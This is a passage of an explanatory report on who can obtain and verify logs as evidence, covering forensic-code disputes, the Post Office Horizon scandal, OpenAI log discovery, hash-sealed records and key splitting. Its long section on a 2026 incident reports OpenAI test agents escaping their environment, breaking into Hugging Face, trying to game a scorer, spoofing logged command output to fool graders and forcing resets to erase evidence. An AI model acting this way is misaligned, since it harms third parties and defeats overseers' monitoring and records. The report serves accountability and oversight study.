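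A New Jersey appeals court reversed the trial judge's refusal to give Pickett better access. It told judges to consider whether the request has a rational basis, including what the defence's experts say they need, how specific the request is, and how the company's property could be safeguarded by a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it. Pickett's experts did not have to identify an error before seeing the code, which would have been nearly impossible.

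Cybergenetics argued that reading TrueAllele's code was the wrong way to test the program. The company's founder, Mark Perlin, calculated that a reviewer reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines. He pointed instead to validation studies, in which scientists run the program on samples whose contributors they already know.

Validation is good evidence about the kinds of sample tested, but it can miss problems that code review finds. New York City's medical examiner had developed and validated a DNA program called the Forensic Statistical Tool. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the city to show the code to a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams. He found a function that removed some of the data from the calculation and was absent from the published descriptions. A protective order kept his finding from other defendants whose cases involved the same program,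 until the news organisation ProPublica persuaded the judge to lift the order in 2017.

Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, argued more broadly in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2018 that criminal courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege. Some courts let companies use this privilege to withhold code from defendants, which can keep information out of a case altogether. Wexler reasoned that trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from taking a company's ideas, and a murder defendant isn't a competitor. A judge can already refuse irrelevant requests and protect relevant code with an order backed by punishment for contempt, so a privilege would only add the power to withhold evidence that the defendant has shown to be relevant. She also warned that companies would claim the privilege too often, because a claim takes little effort and an outsider can't easily tell whether it is justified.

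Developers answer that no punishment can undo a leak. Experts who work for defendants may also work for rivals, and cannot forget what they have read. A company whose code goes to every defendant who asks may decide not to develop forensic software. These risks are real, but they are a better reason to set careful terms of access than to refuse it. Companies accept the risk in patent cases, where the party reading the code is often a direct competitor.

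A purchasing agent's operator could make the same objection about the agent's prompts, its approval rules and its recorder's code. An open log format would narrow the dispute, because the manufacturer's expert could check a hash or read an approval field without the company's code. The expert could then request access only to the part that matters, such as how the recorder determines that somebody has given approval.

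### The Post Office and the computer that courts believed

The British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. Over about 16 years, courts convicted more than 900 people on the basis of Horizon's figures. The Post Office itself brought around 700 of the cases.

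English law made these cases hard to defend. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered the requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, so a sub-postmaster had to find that evidence inside a system she could not inspect.

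Fujitsu had the evidence, in an archive of what happened at each branch's counter and a separate log of known errors. The Post Office's contract allowed it about 720 requests a year for extracts from the archive before it had to pay more. Sub-postmasters had no right to request extracts, and in many prosecutions the Post Office did not obtain the data or obtained it for only part of the period. The Post Office resisted disclosing the error log well into the civil case that 555 sub-postmasters brought. In December 2019 the judge in that case found that the original Horizon had not been "remotely robust" and that Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

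A sealed log can show that nobody altered its entries, but the entries can still be false, as a fault at the Dalmellington branch showed in 2015. A clerk recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not close, so the clerk pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts showed £32,000, so the branch appeared to be missing £24,000. Nobody had altered anything, and every entry could have carried a valid hash. Fujitsu did put digital seals on its archive, and its standard witness statements assured courts that staff checked them when extracting data. The seals protected a false account of the cash, but an expert with access to the entries could have noticed that one delivery was recorded four times.

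Public hashes would have been more useful against remote access. If each branch had kept its own copy of every evening's root, Fujitsu could not have changed past entries unnoticed. It could still have added new transactions that looked like the sub-postmaster's, unless the format had required a signature from a key that only she held.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 and strongly criticised the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose. In 2024, Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute because individual appeals were taking too long. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change the presumption for criminal trials. It suggested leaving everyday material, such as text messages and digital photographs, out of the change, which raises the same problem of definition that the American committee faced. The presumption was still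 law at the end of 2025.

Restoring the old requirement would not be enough by itself, because before 2000 a witness who knew little about a system could often satisfy it with a routine statement that the computer had been working. A better rule might require anyone who relies on a disputed record to disclose the error reports and the underlying log, which the sub-postmasters lacked.

### Twenty million conversations with ChatGPT

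In the Horizon cases, people wanted records about themselves, but the New York Times and other news organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted records about strangers. The news organisations needed to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and the best evidence was its responses to users.

The first dispute was about deletion. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended in September 2025, but it had to retain what it had already saved.

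The news organisations then asked for a sample of 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, dating from December 2022 to November 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that touched on the plaintiffs' works. It argued that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case, which could still leave up to 2,000 relevant conversations. It also argued that a whole conversation reveals more than a single question and answer.

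In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample. She reasoned that even conversations without copied articles are relevant to OpenAI's fair-use defence, because they show what else people use ChatGPT for. She relied on three protections for users: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order already in force. Sidney Stein, the district judge, upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He distinguished the conversations from wiretapped phone calls, because users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.

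OpenAI removed identifying details from the logs with its own software, which finds and masks items such as names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords. This works well for an email address, but less well when someone mentions a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job in one conversation, because the combination can identify them even though no single detail needs masking. The protective order therefore has to cover what the software misses, by forbidding the lawyers and experts to use the logs for anything outside the case.

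The plaintiffs objected to OpenAI's search because the party under suspicion would choose the search terms. The same doubt could apply to the sample. If OpenAI had deposited roots of its logs with an outside witness as it created them, the plaintiffs could have drawn record numbers at random and demanded proof that each conversation came from the original log. Masking would have complicated this, since replacing a name changes the conversation's hash. A neutral expert could have compared the masked and original versions of a few hundred conversations and reported any differences that masking didn't explain.

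### Closed review, and what an open method would add

Judges have several ways to let someone examine a secret without making it public. Each requires the opposing party to take something on trust, and an open verification method reduces a different part of that trust.

A protective order often has more than one level. At the strictest level, only outside lawyers and approved experts may read a document, and their own client may not. In the invoice dispute, this would let the manufacturer's lawyer read the prices the software company charged its other customers. The manufacturer could not see the file, but it could confirm that its lawyer was reading the original by checking the file's hash against a root it had held since Monday. If the company handed over a key that opened a whole batch of records, the order would also have to protect unrelated people whose records were in that batch.

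For source code reviews, the parties commonly set up a secure room. The owner puts the code on a computer without an internet connection, supervises visits, forbids phones and limits how many pages the reviewers may print. These rules prevent copying, but the reviewers also need to know that the code in the room is the version that ran on the day in question, because the company could have repaired a fault since then. If the log holds a hash of the program that was running, the reviewers can build the program from the source code and compare hashes. This works only if building the same code always produces identical bytes, which programmers have to arrange in advance.

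Under Rule 706, a federal judge can appoint an expert who works for neither side. This suits a dispute in which one party has far more money, or in which the log's owner will not trust the opponent's expert. It also makes the result depend on one person's ability. With an open method, the expert could give both sides the hashes and signatures used to check that nobody had altered the log. Each side could then repeat the check without reading the contents, and would have to rely on the expert only to interpret them.

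Defendants have the least access to evidence when it is classified. Under the US Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge may let the government replace a secret document with a summary if the defendant keeps substantially the same ability to mount a defence. In some British civil cases, a special advocate with security clearance sees the secret material on a party's behalf, but then normally needs permission to discuss the case with that party. Nobody can check a summary against a log, because the summary was never in it. If the agency had hashed each field with its own salt, it could release the original record with some fields hidden. The defendant could then confirm that the visible fields dated from before the arrest, as long as an outside body had held the log's root hash since before the arrest. Intelligence agencies may refuse even this, since the time of a record can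 reveal a source.

### Courts and records sealed with hashes

A judge ruling on a hash-chained AI log can draw on cases and statutes about similarly sealed records. In 2018 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China decided a copyright claim in which the plaintiff had paid an outside service to capture a web page and deposit its hash on two public blockchains. Before accepting the evidence, the court examined whether the service was independent of the plaintiff, how the service had captured the page, and whether the deposited hash matched the files in court.

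Under a 2016 Vermont law, a record on a blockchain is self-authenticating if a qualified person certifies how it got there. The law presumes that the record is authentic and its date is correct, but not that its contents are true. In the European Union, a qualified electronic timestamp, issued by an officially supervised provider, carries a legal presumption that its time is accurate and the data are unchanged. A 2024 amendment extended a similar presumption to the order and integrity of records in qualified electronic ledgers. An operator that wants the EU presumptions has to pay an approved provider, even if its own log is mathematically sound.

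In 2021, China's Supreme People's Court set rules for blockchain evidence that treat the periods before and after a record is deposited on the blockchain differently. If the hashes match, a court may presume that nobody has altered the record since the deposit. If the other side gives reasons to doubt that the record was true before then, the court examines where it came from and how it was made. Under such a rule, the administrator who typed "approved" on Tuesday would fail, because the altered record would not match Monday's root. If the entry was already false on Monday, the finance director would have to give the court a reason to examine its origin, such as evidence that the request never reached the phone.

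## Who can see the logs after an AI agent causes harm?

People harmed by an AI agent can get access to its log through a lawsuit, but usually long after they needed it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had to work out within days which of its systems and passwords were no longer safe. Its own records contained part of that information, and OpenAI's contained most of the rest. Neither company knew until 20 July that both sets of records described the same event.

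### What Hugging Face could find out alone

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion by autonomous agents. The company had already analysed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the agents' operator or language model. It published a fuller timeline on 27 July. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, which gives about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613.

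The figure the trade press repeated is therefore accurate but easy to misread. It covers only the actions that Hugging Face recovered, and the agents may have taken more. It also includes 3,779 actions from 9 July, when the agents were still getting out of OpenAI's test environment, two days before they reached Hugging Face's production systems.

Hugging Face reconstructed these actions partly by luck. The agents had used a computer belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, as a staging post, and had left logs there. Hugging Face retrieved some of those logs while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with its own platform logs. If the agents had deleted the logs they left there, Hugging Face would have had only its own.

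Even so, it could see what the agents did but not why. It inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions to ExploitGym, the test of hacking skills that OpenAI was running. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt later read the agents' reasoning. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents instead mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked, because many of them had impossible tasks and hoped to trick the scorer. It also counted about 700 agents in the attack.

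The two companies made the connection by comparing records. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an outside storage account, and warned Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had turned up the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

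### What the outside investigators saw

The evidence was spread across several organisations, and the public saw only a small part of it:

| Record | Who held it | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Hugging Face | A published timeline |
| Logs on the staging computer | A Modal customer, until Hugging Face copied some of them | Counts and descriptions in the timeline |
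| Transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI | About 1,300 for the investigators; up to 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning for the public |
| The agents' improvised message board | OpenAI, which copied it on 20 July | 1.2 million of about 20 million entries for the investigators |
| Files in the storage account | A company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | A description in OpenAI's report |

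Two of the investigators came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

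The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings. For example, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test on 27 June, but the responders on duty advised that nobody needed to stop it. The public knows this from OpenAI's own report, which METR and Redwood neither saw before publication nor checked.

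On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this selection was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test how complete the new set was, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

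This is a good test, and any investigator could use it. Its weakness is that OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts. The agents could also have tampered with the board, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, they had gained administrator rights over the machines it ran on. The investigators thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the messages but could not rule it out. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and they noticed no sign that it had. Depositing a root with an outside witness each day would have given them firmer evidence.

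Some evidence no longer existed or was unavailable. When an agent's working environment reset itself, its transcript lost the most recent actions. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the exact time of each action. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct these, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators could not question it.

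The agents had falsified some of the records. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found such entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. The known cases were small experiments, and the agents' preparations remained visible, but a hash chain would only have made later changes to the log detectable, and the output was already false when it was logged.

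Reading the evidence was also difficult. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading. Its analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, missed data and sometimes favored the agent it was examining. The investigators said they could not rule out deliberate deception. Commercial models refused to process the attack data for Hugging Face, so it ran an openly available model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A small company might get access to a log like this one but be unable to afford the analysis.

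### What the published reports leave out

OpenAI removed details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model, and some figures about the transcripts, from the public version of the investigators' report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and paraphrases replaced some of the others. Several outside companies remain unnamed. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the text.

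METR admits that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry influenced its editing. It stands by its findings, but readers cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher if METR did not need the next company's cooperation.

OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check its main findings. CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement that can help a company argue that an expert's report is confidential legal work. That argument failed for the bank Capital One in 2020, when a US federal court ordered it to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach.

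Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the logs under review does not prove that nothing left Hugging Face's systems.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion while it was happening. By contrast, when an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, the Australian government did not learn of it until September.

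The government could look for the visit in the portal's own logs. A typical web server records the time of each request, the address it came from and the page requested. If OpenAI provided the time and address, staff could find the entries and see which pages the server had sent. Otherwise, they would have to search three months of ordinary traffic for a visitor that may have behaved like any other.

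The portal's logs could not show what the agent kept, whether it passed anything to other agents or why it visited the portal. The government would need OpenAI's transcripts to find out, and it would have to trust that OpenAI had found all the relevant ones. Hugging Face could check OpenAI's account against its own investigation, which it had finished first, but a government that learns of an incident from the operator has only the operator's account to start from.

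### Who has a right to look

The EU's AI Act gives its clearest right of access to authorities. Under Article 21, the provider of a high-risk system must let a national authority see the automatic logs if the authority gives reasons and the provider controls the logs. Like the duty to keep logs, this right has been delayed, and for most high-risk uses it begins in December 2027. Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, request documents that the Act requires.

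Article 78 limits what authorities may do with the information they obtain. They must protect trade secrets and source code, request only data they strictly need, store it securely and delete it once it is no longer necessary. These limits protect the operator, but they may also prevent a regulator that holds the decisive record from passing it to the victim.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. It can demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a provider is complying. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This may include access to the source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

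These powers may not cover much of the Hugging Face case, because the Act excludes research and testing on a model before its release. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. OpenAI could argue that the Commission has no claim to the transcripts of the other model, which OpenAI never intended to release. The Commission might reply that the same evaluation tested both models, and that it cannot judge the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol without the other model's records.

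Illinois's audit law relies on auditors instead of officials. An auditor can examine matters that a company would rather exclude, but must follow the terms of the audit, which may not cover the specific event a victim needs answers about.

Victims have much weaker rights. The AI Act lets anyone complain to an authority and lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions that high-risk systems helped make about them, but neither right includes access to the log. The GDPR is more useful to individuals. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people may learn when and why someone consulted their personal data, though usually not which employee did it. A person whose file an agent had opened could use the same reasoning, but Hugging Face could not, because companies have no such right over their own data.

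A company in Hugging Face's position can negotiate, sue and ask a court to order disclosure, or go to the police. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Police can seize records that a victim cannot demand, but they have no general duty to share them quickly.

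### Evaluators by invitation

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside an AI company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An evaluator who already works at the company when something goes wrong could see records that a later investigator finds missing. METR and Redwood began work more than two weeks after the last attack on Hugging Face.

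The investigators' experience also shows that an embedded evaluator would need access rights that don't depend on the company's agreement. OpenAI shared unredacted transcripts, let the team speak to nine researchers and invited them back when the first selection proved too narrow, which the investigators called an excellent precedent. But OpenAI had to agree to each of these steps, and an evaluator on the same terms could not have insisted on the second and third visits.

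A stronger agreement would let evaluators choose their own sample, extend the review period if the evidence points to earlier events, and publish their conclusions without the company's approval, except where they involve genuine secrets. It would also settle whether evaluators may warn a victim directly. Under a voluntary promise, the company can change any of these terms or end the arrangement, and a victim such as Hugging Face has no right to enforce it. The Commission can compel answers, but it has no staff inside the company and has to know what to ask for.

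### Logs that expire before anyone asks

None of these rights helps if the operator has already deleted the log. If the Medicare portal had kept its logs for 90 days, the record of a visit on 10 June would have been deleted on 8 September, perhaps a few days before the government heard about the visit. Australia's *Information Security Manual*, the government's guidance for its agencies, recommends keeping event logs searchable for at least 12 months, so an agency that followed it would still have had the record. The AI Act's six-month requirement for high-risk systems would also have been enough, though only just if the news had come in December.

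In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. Microsoft suspected that the key was stolen in 2021 but said that, because of its retention policies, it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft. The US State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for more detailed logs than most customers received. Microsoft later made more of those logs available at no extra charge and extended the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days.

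A witnessed root can't restore deleted records, and an operator that deleted them on schedule can truthfully say it followed its policy. But keeping all logs for years puts privacy at risk, because they contain a lot of other people's data. A compromise is to keep logs for a short time by default and stop deletion as soon as an alarm goes off. On 5 July, when OpenAI found that someone had taken over the server its agents used for software packages, it took the server offline and preserved its storage. This is probably why its report can trace the agents' first posted request back to 12 May, even though nobody knew at the time of the alarm that Hugging Face would be involved. But an automatic hold works only if somebody or something notices the incident, and the victim is often the last to learn of it.

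Some records last only minutes. Agents in the July incident tried to force their environments to reset because a reset would have removed recent actions from the transcript. The investigators saw no successful attempt, but a successful one might have erased the evidence. To prevent this loss, an operator has to copy each record out of the agent's reach as soon as the recorder writes it.

### Where to keep the log, and who holds the key

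The July records stayed with OpenAI until it chose to share them. An operator could instead send copies to an outside custodian or a regulator. It could also encrypt the copies and split the key among several parties, so no single party can read them.

Adi Shamir published a simple way to divide a key in 1979. Suppose a customer, an operator and a neutral organisation want any two of them to be able to open a log. A program chooses a random number a and calculates a share for each holder i:

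share<sub>i</sub> = key + a × i (mod p)

p is a prime number, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. With a key of 7, a random number a of 5 and a prime of 17, the three shares are 12, 0 and 5. The first two holders subtract 12 from 0 and get −12, which is 5 mod 17. This is a, and subtracting it from 12 gives them the key. A holder with only one share learns nothing about the key, because every possible key fits that share with some value of a. Real keys are far larger numbers. Other methods let the holders decrypt a single record together without assembling the key, so opening record 3 doesn't open the rest.

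Each arrangement copes differently when something goes wrong:

| Who can read the copies | Honest mistake | Cover-up | Theft from the store | Politically motivated demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator alone | A quick answer, on the operator's word | The operator can delete or rewrite the log | Exposes one company's logs | The operator may resist, or comply in secret |
| An outside custodian | Both sides can work from the same copy | The original survives if it reached the custodian | Exposes many companies' logs | The government can bypass the operator |
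| A regulator | A small error may become an enforcement case | The original survives if it reached the regulator | Exposes a whole industry's logs | Little protection from the regulator's own government |
| Any two of three key holders | Slower, because two have to respond | The customer and the neutral holder can act together | Exposes encrypted records, and perhaps their times and sizes | The government needs two holders |

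When an agent makes an honest mistake, such as reading $4,800 as $48,000, the operator is the best custodian of the log because it can find the error in minutes. The customer has to trust the operator's account, but that matters less when the operator admits the error and returns the money. Splitting the log's decryption key among several parties adds delay, and the log can become unreadable if too many parties lose their shares. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design such systems, had to repeat its own election because one of three trustees lost his share of the key and the system required all three. The new election required two of the three shares.

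An operator that holds the only copy of a log can cover up what happened. Giving a copy to an outside custodian is safer if the custodian receives records promptly and doesn't depend on the operator for most of its income. Split keys stop the operator from keeping the log away from everyone else, though it still has its own readable copy. The operator could also send the custodian meaningless encrypted data, which nobody would notice until they needed the log. The key holders can guard against this by opening a few random records each month and checking that they make sense.

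A theft of logs is more serious when more of them are stored in one place. A regulator that stored readable logs from every AI company would hold prices, passwords and medical details from thousands of unrelated businesses. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken records of background investigations covering 21.5 million people.

When a government makes a *political demand* for a log, the log's privacy can depend on whether anyone is willing to refuse. In 2017 the US Department of Justice obtained a warrant for records of a website that had helped to organise protests at President Trump's inauguration. DreamHost, which hosted the site, said the warrant would have covered 1.3 million visitors' internet addresses. It challenged the warrant, and the government narrowed it. A custodian with less money or courage might have handed over everything. If two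 of three key holders must agree and they are in different countries, one government can't easily get the log by pressing a single company, but the arrangement also slows down a court with a good reason to see it.

### The operators' case and the victims' case

Operators have strong reasons to limit who sees a raw log. The transcripts from July described weaknesses in other companies' software, some of them new, and contained working credentials. If OpenAI had published them in the first week, it would have helped attackers before the affected companies could make repairs. The transcripts also reveal how OpenAI trains its models. Operators also fear that a record they share to help a victim will be used as evidence against them, which may lead them to record less or avoid inviting investigators. The investigators worried about discouraging other developers, which suggests that this fear has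 some basis.

Delay is often the biggest problem for the affected party. It has to replace passwords, warn customers and decide what to shut down while the operator is still deciding what to share. It also can't rely on the operator to define the incident. The dates OpenAI gave for the incident left out its agents' improvised message boards in May and their attacks on its own systems after 13 July, though it described both elsewhere. A victim might have started by asking about the events in May, because warnings that nobody acted on could show that the harm was avoidable.

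The operators' reasons for withholding logs apply mainly to publishing whole transcripts. They are much weaker reasons not to tell a victim, quickly and privately, which of its accounts an agent used, when, and what the agent took, since selective disclosure can leave out the rest. An operator may still fear being sued, but withholding the evidence doesn't make a victim's claim less valid.

Hugging Face was also unusually well placed because it has its own security team, OpenAI was one of its customers, and both companies wanted to be seen to cooperate. On 21 July, eight days before the outside investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The owners of the 14 Hugging Face credentials that the agents found in a public dataset were not in a comparable position. Under the AI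 Act, an owner who wants to know whether an agent used their account, and what it did there, can complain to an authority but cannot demand the log.
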